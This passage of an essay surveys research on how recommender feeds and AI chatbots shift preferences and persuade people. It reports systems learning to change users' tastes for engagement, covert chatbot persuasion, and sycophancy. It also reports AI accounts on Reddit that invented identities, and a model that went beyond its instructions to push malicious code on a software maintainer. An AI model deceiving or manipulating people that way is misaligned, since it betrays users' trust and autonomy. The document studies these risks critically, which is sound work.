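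With left-wing users, the program spent roughly the first quarter of each run learning what they liked, then recommended mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. Seeing these articles made them more partisan, so they clicked more often when the program went back to left-wing articles. The program learned to exploit every type of user except centrists.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". By their test, a recommender exploits tampering if, in at least some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations could not affect preferences. The same test works for the two feeds. If tastes could not change, Feed O would stay at 8 minutes a day and collect 224 minutes in four weeks, fewer than N's 280, so the company would not choose it.

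Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, also used simulated users. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning pushed the users' varied tastes towards the same point. Even a recommender that looked only at the next click did this, to a lesser degree. Carroll and colleagues propose that, before releasing a new recommender, companies use records of past behaviour to predict how it would change people. They also trained a recommender that was penalised for moving tastes away from where they would have drifted under random recommendations, and it still got engagement.

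Both simulations show that a learning system tends to change people's tastes if it can and if doing so increases its reward. Neither shows how much real feeds change tastes, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, and Carroll and colleagues based theirs on an existing model of how preferences change. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured the extent of undesirable influence in practice.

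Short tests can also mislead platforms about the effect of a ranking change. Cunningham and colleagues describe how YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy. After three weeks people were watching 0.5 percent less, so a test that ended then would have favoured the old ranking, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group.

### Which preferences should count

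By the fourth week, the user of Feed O may be perfectly happy with it. Sunstein's test is whether she is better off by her own standards, but those standards have changed since week one. Mary's case is similar, since she would have approved of whichever health plan her employer chose, but here the feed has changed what the user wants.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem mathematically, using the example of Bob, who does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first showing counts as −100 because Bob hates it, and each later one counts as +100 because he now loves them. A system that maximises the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because the total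 is then positive. Feed O has the same pattern of an early loss and a later gain.

The system could follow Bob's original preferences instead, and would then leave him alone. But if he were already a conspiracy theorist when it started, it would keep him one, and would pull him back if he began to doubt. Following someone's original preferences can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that followed that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Judging by Bob's final preferences is worse, because the system could do anything to him as long as he approved at the end.

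Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious rule lets a system act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system at all, which in Bob's case prevents the system from doing anything.

They also point out that a welcome change could produce the same numbers. Suppose Feed O replaced a taste for celebrity gossip with a taste for chess. The minutes would be identical, but many people would think the user better off. So engagement data can't show whether a change in taste is good, and neither can a mathematical rule that ignores what the tastes are for. A company can at least find out whether its feed changes tastes, and ask users beforehand whether they would want the change.

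### What experiments on real feeds have found

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to give some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms. Cunningham and colleagues put the average drop over three months at 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. The users also saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook.

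But their political attitudes did not detectably change, and neither did their affective polarization, the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one. Related experiments on Meta's platforms also found no effect on polarization from removing political advertisements, or from showing people fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources.

These results are good evidence against the idea that ranking has a large effect on people's politics that disappears once the ranking stops. They are weaker evidence about how ranking affects people who have never used a ranked feed, because most participants had used one before the experiment began.

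*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching X's ranked feed on and off. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, those switched to the ranked one used X more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25 percent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among the roughly 3,800 who had been using the ranked feed, switching it off had no significant effect on political views. Because this group was larger, a lack of participants is unlikely to explain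 the difference.

Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarization, consistent with the 2020 results. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such attitudes are too settled to change in a few weeks, while opinions about current events change more easily.

The effect was probably one-way because the ranked feed changed whom people followed. It contained more posts by conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed did, and far fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in their chronological feeds. By the end of the study, those chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. A user who returned to the chronological feed to get away from the ranking software would have little reason to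 suspect its continuing influence, since she had chosen to follow those accounts herself.

This is the closest experiments on real users have come to Feed O, but it does not show that X's software picked those posts because of their lasting effect. The results come from one platform in one summer, and Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

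Experiments that find no effect may still miss one, because they change the feeds of a few thousand people and leave everyone else's alone. If ranking rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists may write more of them. Users with chronological feeds will read those posts too, so comparing them with users of ranked feeds would not reveal this effect. Milli and colleagues raise this point in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They found that tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking left readers feeling warmer towards their own political side and colder towards the other than tweets from a chronological feed did. They measured these feelings straight after each tweet, so the result does not show that the feelings last.

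Some effects may also be too small for most experiments to detect. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 17,000 people in each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations. Such an effect would matter little to any one user, but it could add up across a platform with billions of users.

### Feeds designed to reduce hostility

Researchers have also tested their own rankings. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder political posts before they reached users' "For You" feeds on X. Moving hostile and anti-democratic posts up increased affective polarization, and moving them down reduced it, according to the evidence review in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*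 (2025). After ten days, the change was about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test, with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. The researchers assigned people to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives. One alternative moved compassionate and curious posts up and insulting ones down, and another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum. Together the five reduced affective polarization by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, which would undo about two and a half years of the long-term rise in US affective polarization. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

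The estimate only just reached statistical significance. Far fewer people answered the final survey than took part, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that those who dropped out differed from those who stayed. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people read social media on their phones, so the effect could be larger if a platform made the change itself.

The effect of 0.03 and the 0.12 that Gauthier and colleagues found are far smaller than the pension default's 1.0 on the scale researchers use to compare nudges. The comparison is rough, because political attitudes are harder to change than enrolment in a pension plan. But if control means reliably getting an intended outcome, these experiments show that feeds influence what people think without controlling it. Feeds have a clearer effect on how much time people spend on them, which is also what platforms measure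 and adjust for.

A company's existing ranking does not always keep people on its platform the longest. The less divisive alternative rankings reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but raised daily use of X by 0.32 minutes.

Users with re-ranked feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially when the ranking added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. They also became cooler towards their own party as well as warmer towards the other. Some might welcome both changes and others might resent them. A platform that introduced such a ranking for everyone would be acting paternalistically in Thaler and Sunstein's sense, and would have to ask its users whether they wanted these changes.

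## Sunstein's proposal for AI choice engines and the case against it

Sunstein proposes *choice engines*, tools that take facts about a person and recommend what to choose. The company behind a feed uses similar knowledge about each user mainly to hold her attention, whereas a choice engine would use it to help her make better choices. Sunstein introduced the idea in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) and developed it at length in *Brave New World?* (2024). In *Liberal AI* (2026) he went further and argued that such advice could respect people's dignity and make their lives "more free".

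### Why the same nudge can miss the people who need it

Sunstein starts from research on three nudges that treat everyone alike. Calorie labels help some people choose better meals, but they seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on those who struggle with it, who may order the same meal as before and feel ashamed of it. Home energy reports, which tell households how much energy they use, save money on average, and the average household would pay to receive them, though some would pay not to. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks also have less effect on people with self-control problems, and in one large sample the average person would have paid about a dollar to avoid seeing them.

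A nudge can therefore change behaviour as intended and still leave people worse off overall. Suppose a warning persuades 30 of 100 customers to give up soda, but 25 of them drank only a can a week and enjoyed it. The ten customers who drink a litre a day carry on and feel worse about it. If evaluators counted only the customers who quit, they would judge the warning a success.

Sunstein accepts that automatic enrolment could go wrong in the same way. This concession is close to Rizzo and Whitman's objection that planners know too little about each person. A choice engine is a way to collect the knowledge they lack.

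### How an engine would arrive at its advice

The simplest engine is a filter. A buyer asks for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and runs for eight hours, and the engine lists the models that qualify. A chatbot can do this too. In 2024 Sunstein told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and he thought its breed suggestions were excellent. He knows a lot about dogs, so he was in a good position to judge.

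A more ambitious engine would also correct mistakes. Sunstein's main example is *present bias*, giving too little weight to one's own future. He cites a study in which car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs like 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. If one car costs $800 more than another but saves $2,000 in fuel, in today's money, a buyer with this bias values the saving at only $320 to $780. She therefore takes the cheaper car and ends up $1,200 worse off. An engine could count the fuel in full and label the cars Good, Better and Best. Or it could show her only one car, marked "Best For You", and let her ask for the others.

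Sunstein would also let engines consider harm to other people, which he discusses in *AI, Reducing Internalities and Externalities* (2024) too. When ranking cars, an engine might add $100 to a car's cost for every ton of carbon the car will emit. He leaves open whether engines should do this for everyone or only on request, and suggests showing buyers the rankings with and without this charge. Showing both matters because a buyer who sees "Best For You" will assume that the engine considered only her own interests.

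### From mild to high paternalism

An employer that knows an employee's age and salary could use a choice engine to enrol her in the pension fund most likely to suit her, rather than giving everyone the same one. If the engine only gave her a list of suitable funds, Sunstein would not call it paternalistic. He describes the paternalism of other versions as mild, moderate or high. He doesn't define mild paternalism, but a personalised default that she can change with one click would fit the term.

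A moderately paternalistic engine would make it harder for her to pick a fund with high fees. It might show her a warning, ask her to confirm her choice and require several extra clicks. A highly paternalistic engine would forbid every fund except the one it rated best for her, or make the others extremely hard to choose.

Only the mild version is clearly a nudge. The moderate one makes leaving harder on purpose, which is also how companies keep customers in subscriptions they no longer want. Sunstein calls helpful obstacles "light patterns", to distinguish them from the "dark patterns" that harm consumers. But an employee who meets four extra screens can't tell from them whether they are there to help or to harm. The high version removes the freedom to choose otherwise, so it is paternalism but no longer libertarian. Sunstein also has in mind engines that the law would authorise or even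 require, so people might not be free to do without one.

### The dangers Sunstein concedes

If a choice engine used only age and income, it would repeat the faults of uniform nudges. *The Basic B\*\*\* Effect* (2025) found that people who delegated choices to AI agents ended up with less distinctive choices. Personalising the agents reduced this effect, and in one study the personalised agents' selections were more distinctive than the participants' own. Personalisation can therefore help if the engine has the right information.

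An engine might also have biases of its own, either human ones or new ones that nobody has named yet. Flattery is a likely one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, in which a chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was already inclined to do. An engine with this bias might give a short-sighted buyer more reasons to take the cheaper car. But talking to the chatbot brought people's choices closer together on average, so it did not simply reinforce their first leanings.

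The most serious danger is that a choice engine's owner may want to exploit people's mistakes. Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car. It recommended showing customers even more expensive models first, quoting the monthly payment instead of the total price, and adding a decoy that makes the target car look like good value. The guide included ethical caveats, but a seller could ignore them.

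Knowing the customer would make such a seller more effective. In an experiment in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI system gave everyone the same recommendation and evidence but tailored its arguments to some participants' circumstances. Tailoring raised the share who reconsidered from 35.0 to 59.2 percent, but made no detectable difference to how much participants trusted or liked the system, or how correct they thought it was. A company could therefore use tailoring to influence its customers more without changing how they rate its engine. In *Algorithmic Harm* (2026), Sunstein and Bar-Gill add that unsophisticated consumers are especially vulnerable.

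Sunstein proposes updating consumer protection law for AI, restricting hidden fees, and restricting options that are plainly worse than another on offer. These rules would work best against abuses that leave evidence in a contract, such as a fee. An engine that ranked its owner's funds slightly too high would be harder to catch, because a regulator would have to compare the advice that thousands of different people received.

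### McCord's objection

All these dangers come from badly made or badly used engines. In Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* (2026), a reply to "Liberal AI", Brendan McCord objects to engines that work. By McCord's account, Sunstein thinks John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek defend free choice on the grounds that people know their own circumstances best. That defense would weaken if an AI system came to know those circumstances better. McCord also finds in Mill the argument that people form their character and judgment by choosing, and that these powers are "improved only by being used".

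His argument can be set out in steps:

1. People develop judgment by making choices, and lose it if they stop.
2. A choice engine does the weighing that a choice would otherwise require.
3. So someone who relies on an engine for years may get better outcomes while her own judgment weakens.
4. The right to opt out protects her only if she can judge when to use it.
5. The engine steers her towards what she would choose if she were well informed and unbiased, and the engine decides what counts as a bias.
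6. So an engine can keep every option open and improve her life by its own measure, while it gradually replaces her standards with its own.

McCord distinguishes agency, which is being able to get what one wants, from autonomy, which is deciding what to want. He thinks Sunstein's two tests, welfare and freedom of choice, measure only agency.

### Whether choosing trains judgment

There is some evidence that practice improves choices. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, notes that people tend to overvalue things because they own them, but that this tendency weakens as they gain experience of trading. Herzog and Hertwig (2025), in *Boosting*, point out that the best-known experiments on bias gave people little practice or feedback. Earlier research that provided both had found people much better at reasoning about probability.

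This supports McCord where people choose often and soon see the results, as with food or everyday spending, but it supports him less on pensions. An employee picks a fund once or twice and learns decades later how it turned out, so an engine that picks it for her takes away very little practice. The studies McCord cites on lost skills are mostly about schoolwork and programming, not decisions about how to live.

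Whether an engine does all the weighing depends on its design and on the user. "Best For You" leaves the user little to decide, but Sunstein also imagines a "Tell Me Everything" version. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 21 people managed an investment portfolio with AI help. When the system recommended funds, 45 percent of their trades followed its suggestions. One participant admitted following the advice without much thought, while another felt it had made him reflect more.

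Sunstein's best reply builds on his earlier point that people often want someone else to handle a decision. A patient who takes the pills her cardiologist prescribes still governs her own life, and so does a driver who follows a satnav. On this view, autonomy requires people to use their own judgment on what matters to them, so most people can let an engine choose their laptop without losing autonomy.

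This is convincing for laptops and probably for index funds, but the comparison weakens as the engine advises on more kinds of decisions. A cardiologist advises on one part of life, and the patient can ask another doctor. McCord imagines one system that advises on cars, insurance, investments, medical treatment and careers. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) similarly contrasts satnavs and calculators with current AI, which will help with almost anything.

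A driver also knows her destination before she switches on the satnav, but people choosing a career often don't know what they want, and working that out is much of the task. The same is true of choosing a romantic partner, which Sunstein includes among the decisions an engine might help with. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) warns that AI guidance can make people feel they have chosen a path even when they had little chance to test or revise the choice.

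Sunstein's experiment with dogs illustrates McCord's point about opting out. Sunstein could have spotted a bad list, but a first-time owner would have had to trust it unless she asked a friend or tried a rival engine. Asking a friend would protect her only if the friend had learned about dogs from somewhere else.

### Who decides what is a bias

McCord is right that an engine can't correct a bias without a standard for how people ought to choose, as Sunstein's discussion of present bias shows. Sunstein imagines John, who thinks of next year's John as a different person and doesn't much care what happens to him. Sunstein sets this view aside and assumes that rational people care about their whole lives. The assumption is reasonable but philosophical, and an engine that relied on it would correct John whether or not he agreed.

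The facts can be unclear too. Sunstein cites the study in which buyers undervalue fuel savings, but also others in which buyers pay close attention to those savings. If researchers with data on many purchases disagree, an engine will struggle to tell whether one woman wants the cheaper car because she is short-sighted or because she needs the $800 for rent.

But McCord goes too far when he says that the engine must decide, because the buyer could decide instead. Sunstein's idea of showing a ranking with and without harm to others would also work for biases. The engine could rank the cars once with fuel costs counted in full and once with fuel costs given the weight her past choices imply, and let her judge which ranking is mistaken. This would largely answer McCord for a single purchase. It works less well over many years, because by then her idea of a mistake may have come from the engine,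 just as Bob's final preferences came from the system that showed him conspiracy theories. McCord also expects her to defer more as the engine's judgment becomes better than hers.

### AI that questions instead of steering

Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that many people would want personalised nudges. A health agency can put a gruesome warning on a can of soda, but few people would buy an assistant that showed them one. He concludes that such nudges make sense only if somebody other than the user largely controls the AI.

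That conclusion is too strong, because some people do want an assistant that gets in their way. Herzog and Hertwig describe an app called one sec, which makes users wait a few seconds before opening apps they have said they want to use less. After six weeks, users were opening those apps 57 percent less often and were more satisfied with their use of social media. But they had chosen the apps and the delay themselves, whereas a legally required engine would make those choices for them.

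Koralus's stronger objection is that the public can't hold anyone to account for nudges that differ from person to person, as with the diners who each see a different counter. He thinks a general notice that an assistant "may contain nudges in the public interest" would be about as useful as a cookie banner.

Koralus would rather have AI that behaves like a good philosophy tutor, who has her own views but doesn't try to persuade the student of them. She raises the questions that any serious view has to answer, and the student may answer them differently from her. The aim is a judgment that the student would still hold after considering the relevant questions, which Koralus calls "erotetic equilibrium". For example, when he is in a hurry he orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and he would make the same choice if he stopped to think. If the ordering app advertised the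 day's most popular dish, he might order that for fear of missing out, a reason he would reject on reflection.

Questions can steer people too. An adviser who asks only about fees will turn clients against expensive funds without recommending anything. Koralus recognises that questions can be manipulative, and he requires that the AI itself seek the truth and that its user own and control it. Ownership would keep a company from changing the questions later, but the user still might not know whether the original questions were good.

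He reports no trial of such a system, but Reicherts and colleagues tested something similar. Their participants used both the version that recommended funds and one that asked them to write down a plan and then commented on it. The second version took an average of 17.5 minutes, compared with 8.6 for the first, and most of the extra time went into writing the plan. Its results were slightly better on some measures and slightly worse on others. For instance, people added 3.0 countries to their portfolios instead of 2.3, but improved the balance between industries a little less. The study had only 21 participants, too few to show that either method is more accurate.

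More participants were confident in their decisions after recommendations than after comments (86 percent against 67), but fewer were satisfied once they saw how their investments had done (43 percent against 67). Eleven preferred the recommendations and ten preferred the comments.

The extra time seems typical. In *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026), people took about twice as long to revise a maths problem when the AI asked questions as when it told them what to do. Asking questions may also reduce users' trust in the AI, as *Engaging with AI* (2025) found, though that is a loss only if the AI deserved the trust. At nine extra minutes each, ten decisions a day would take another hour and a half. The extra time is reasonable for choosing a career, but few people would spend it on choosing a shaver.

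### Teaching people to choose

Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff proposed another alternative in 2017, the *boost*, which improves a person's ability to make her own choices and leaves her to decide whether to use that ability. According to Herzog and Hertwig, people tend to return to their old behaviour when a nudge ends, while the effect of a lasting boost should remain. A boost requires attention and cooperation, so nobody can receive one without noticing.

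One boost teaches people to interpret medical evidence. Suppose 10 percent of a clinic's patients have sepsis. Of those, 80 percent have certain symptoms, and so do 10 percent of the other patients. To work out how likely a patient with the symptoms is to have sepsis, people learn to picture 100 patients. Ten have sepsis, and eight of these have the symptoms. Of the other 90, nine have the symptoms. So 8 of the 17 patients with the symptoms, or 47 percent, have sepsis. People learned the method in less than two hours and were just as good at it three months later.

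A boost for pensions could be even shorter. By the "rule of 72", money that grows at *x* percent a year doubles about every 72/*x* years. It doubles every 12 years at 6 percent, but every 18 if fees reduce growth to 4 percent. Over 36 years, a sum would grow eightfold at 6 percent and only fourfold at 4 percent. An employee who knows the rule can use it to see how much a high fee costs her and to check a choice engine's advice. This would partly answer McCord's worry about opting out.

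Boosts take time at the start but save it later. Simple rules can also be accurate. Herzog and Hertwig describe a six-item checklist that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. It was wrong 34 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a more complicated statistical model. But researchers used machine learning to build the checklist, and it covers only one decision. Someone without a choice engine would need another rule for mortgages and another for health insurance.

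People can also combine a boost with a choice engine. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) suggests giving a chatbot a standing instruction to play devil's advocate. The instruction takes a minute to set up, and from then on the user has both sides to weigh.

Herzog and Hertwig acknowledge that few studies have tracked the long-term effects of boosts, and that boosts could increase inequality because they require ability and motivation. An employee who never returns her pension form, for example, is unlikely to attend a two-hour class on probability. McCord predicts a similar divide among users of choice engines, where people used to deliberating will treat the engine as a tool and others will defer to it. Boosts may therefore mainly help the people who least need them, which is the fault Sunstein found in calorie labels.

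## Eight weeks with a secretly persuasive chatbot

A choice engine makes its recommendations openly, but a chatbot could also secretly push an opinion on someone who only wanted help with a spreadsheet. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this over eight weeks with 3,160 people, randomly assigned to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

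Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100 and their ratings have a standard deviation of 25. The secret chatbot would move the average rating by less than one point, and the open conversation would move it by nine. If 20 percent of users would otherwise have given the chatbot's answer to the yes-or-no question, 21 percent would give it after the secret persuasion and 41 percent after the open conversation. The two measures need not change in proportion, because someone near the middle of the scale can switch from no to yes after only a small change in their rating.

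If the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of nearly 0.09 standard deviations. The secret chatbot may therefore have had no effect, or one as large as 0.12, the effect Gauthier and colleagues found when they switched people to X's ranked feed. Even an effect of 0.12 would be only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

### Why one conversation did more

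The most likely reason is that many users of the secret chatbot rarely encountered its arguments. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. The open conversation guaranteed that people received the message, but the secret chatbot could argue its case only when the user brought up one particular policy. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails may not do that for weeks.

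The secret chatbot had about 9 percent of the effect of the open conversation. This could be because the topic came up with only 9 percent of users, and the secret arguments moved them as much as an open conversation would have. In that case, a chatbot that found excuses to raise the topic could have had around ten times the influence. But the average would be about the same if the topic came up with everyone and the secret arguments were a tenth as effective. Raising the topic more often might then have achieved little, and users might have wondered why the chatbot kept mentioning the same policy.

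Secret arguments could well be weaker even when users hear them. A chatbot helping with a tax return can add only a sentence or two about tax policy before it strays from the task. People who know an AI is trying to persuade them may also try to please the researchers by exaggerating how much they changed their minds, which would inflate the figure for the open conversation.

An AI may lose little influence by disclosing that it is an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine, and they changed their minds more.

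The eight-week experiment can't show whether secrecy helped or hurt, because the secret and open persuaders also differed in how much they got to say. A fourth group could have separated the two effects, with a chatbot that led each user into one long conversation about the policy without revealing its aim. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. That conclusion is reasonable for chatbots that wait for users to raise a topic.

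### How AI beat champion debaters

An AI that has someone's full attention can be very persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments with 19,145 people in which recent models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

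In most of these conversations, a participant rated from 0 to 100 how much she agreed with one of ten British policy proposals, chatted for about 14 minutes with a persuader who argued for it, and then rated her agreement again. Nobody told her whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

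| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with the control group (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching lasted eight hours and let the debaters see what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They learned to make more factual claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

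Speed and volume explain most of the AI's lead. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive.

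The limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't show how much each of them matters. It also doesn't explain why more claims persuade people. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular listener. People may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The AI would then be partly bypassing their judgment, which is how this kind of influence becomes manipulation. Participants were poor at checking what they heard, since those who received a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the persuader had lied.

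Personalisation seems to matter less, at least in politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that a conversation with an AI was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same AI. Tailoring the answers to people's attitudes and demographics had little effect, according to *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026). This counts against the fear that personalisation is what makes AI persuasive, although in *Annie, Are You Okay?* tailoring did make people more willing to reconsider.

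If the AI's main strength is the number of claims it can make, it has to give up most of that strength to persuade secretly. Someone who asked for a lasagne recipe would become suspicious if the AI recited 37 claims about economic policy.

The effects of open persuasion also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If the 0.36 from the open conversation faded at similar rates, about 0.14 would remain after one month and 0.05 after ten. That is close to what the secret chatbot achieved, although its effect might fade too. Some of the AI's effect in the follow-up lasted for months, which suggests that participants were not just telling researchers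 what they wanted to hear.

### Secret AI accounts on Reddit

Users of the secretly persuasive chatbot knew that they were talking to an AI, but not that it was trying to persuade them. In an experiment on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people expected persuasion but didn't know that some of it came from AI. Members of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there between November 2024 and March 2025.

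*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that 33 of these accounts posted. For each post, AI models wrote 16 possible replies, an AI judge ranked them, and an account published the top-ranked one after a random delay. In one version of the experiment, the software first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history.

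The AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma, in 43 percent of the comments. It appealed to personal experience in 65 percent and cited outside sources in 75 percent. In most comments, it both conceded something to the other person and disagreed with them. The AI comments were more adversarial than counter-arguments by human members of the forum and made more use of authority.

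An invented life story is a lie, like the false calorie count in the cafeteria. It can lead people to give extra weight to a comment about trauma because they think a counsellor wrote it. The secretly persuasive chatbot in the eight-week experiment didn't need a false identity, because its users already had a reason to talk to it.

Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account, so some people said the comments had changed their minds. It is hard to tell how much the deception contributed, because the public archive doesn't identify which comments the researchers personalised, and because forum members had asked for arguments against their views, which few people do elsewhere.

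The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum in April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. A university team kept up the deception for four months, which suggests that a company or a government could do so too.

### Persuasion outside experiments

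In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI has had almost no persuasive effect outside experiments. He thinks experiments make persuasion easy because participants have already agreed to pay attention. In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of this spending but did badly, and polls in key races had underestimated their opponents by about four points. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations in the report gained traction with a real audience.

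His evidence about conversations is more relevant to chatbots. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that use AI to text with voters, sometimes to persuade them. One campaign reported that 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is two or three of every thousand voters targeted. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in the journal *Science*, likewise reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

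Simon also thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But a lower price doesn't help a campaign much if it soon runs out of voters who will talk to its chatbot.

Some of Tadepalli's evidence is weaker than it looks. An advertisement made with AI still can't answer a viewer's objections. A party can also lose an election for other reasons, even if its advertisements worked. And the influence operations that companies expose may be clumsier than the ones they miss.

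Tadepalli's examples also mostly involve outsiders who have to win people's attention, whereas a company whose chatbot people use every day already has it. He deliberately leaves out AI that controls a platform. The chatbot experiment comes closer to testing this kind of power, because participants used the chatbot for eight weeks and didn't have to agree to a political conversation. Its small effect is therefore better evidence than the midterms that hidden persuasion is hard, at least on a single topic.

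Average effects are also a poor guide to cases where an AI needs to persuade only one person. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which a model went beyond its instructions and tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. Such an attempt could fail with most people and still do serious harm if one maintainer agreed.

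### More topics, more time and other methods

A real assistant could have hidden leanings on many topics. If each topic comes up in conversations with 9 percent of users in eight weeks, an assistant with leanings on 50 topics would get four or five chances to persuade the average user. If those leanings all favoured the same party, they might also change that user's general outlook. The experimental chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, but a company with a political aim would push everyone in the same direction, and a shift of one percentage point could then decide a close referendum.

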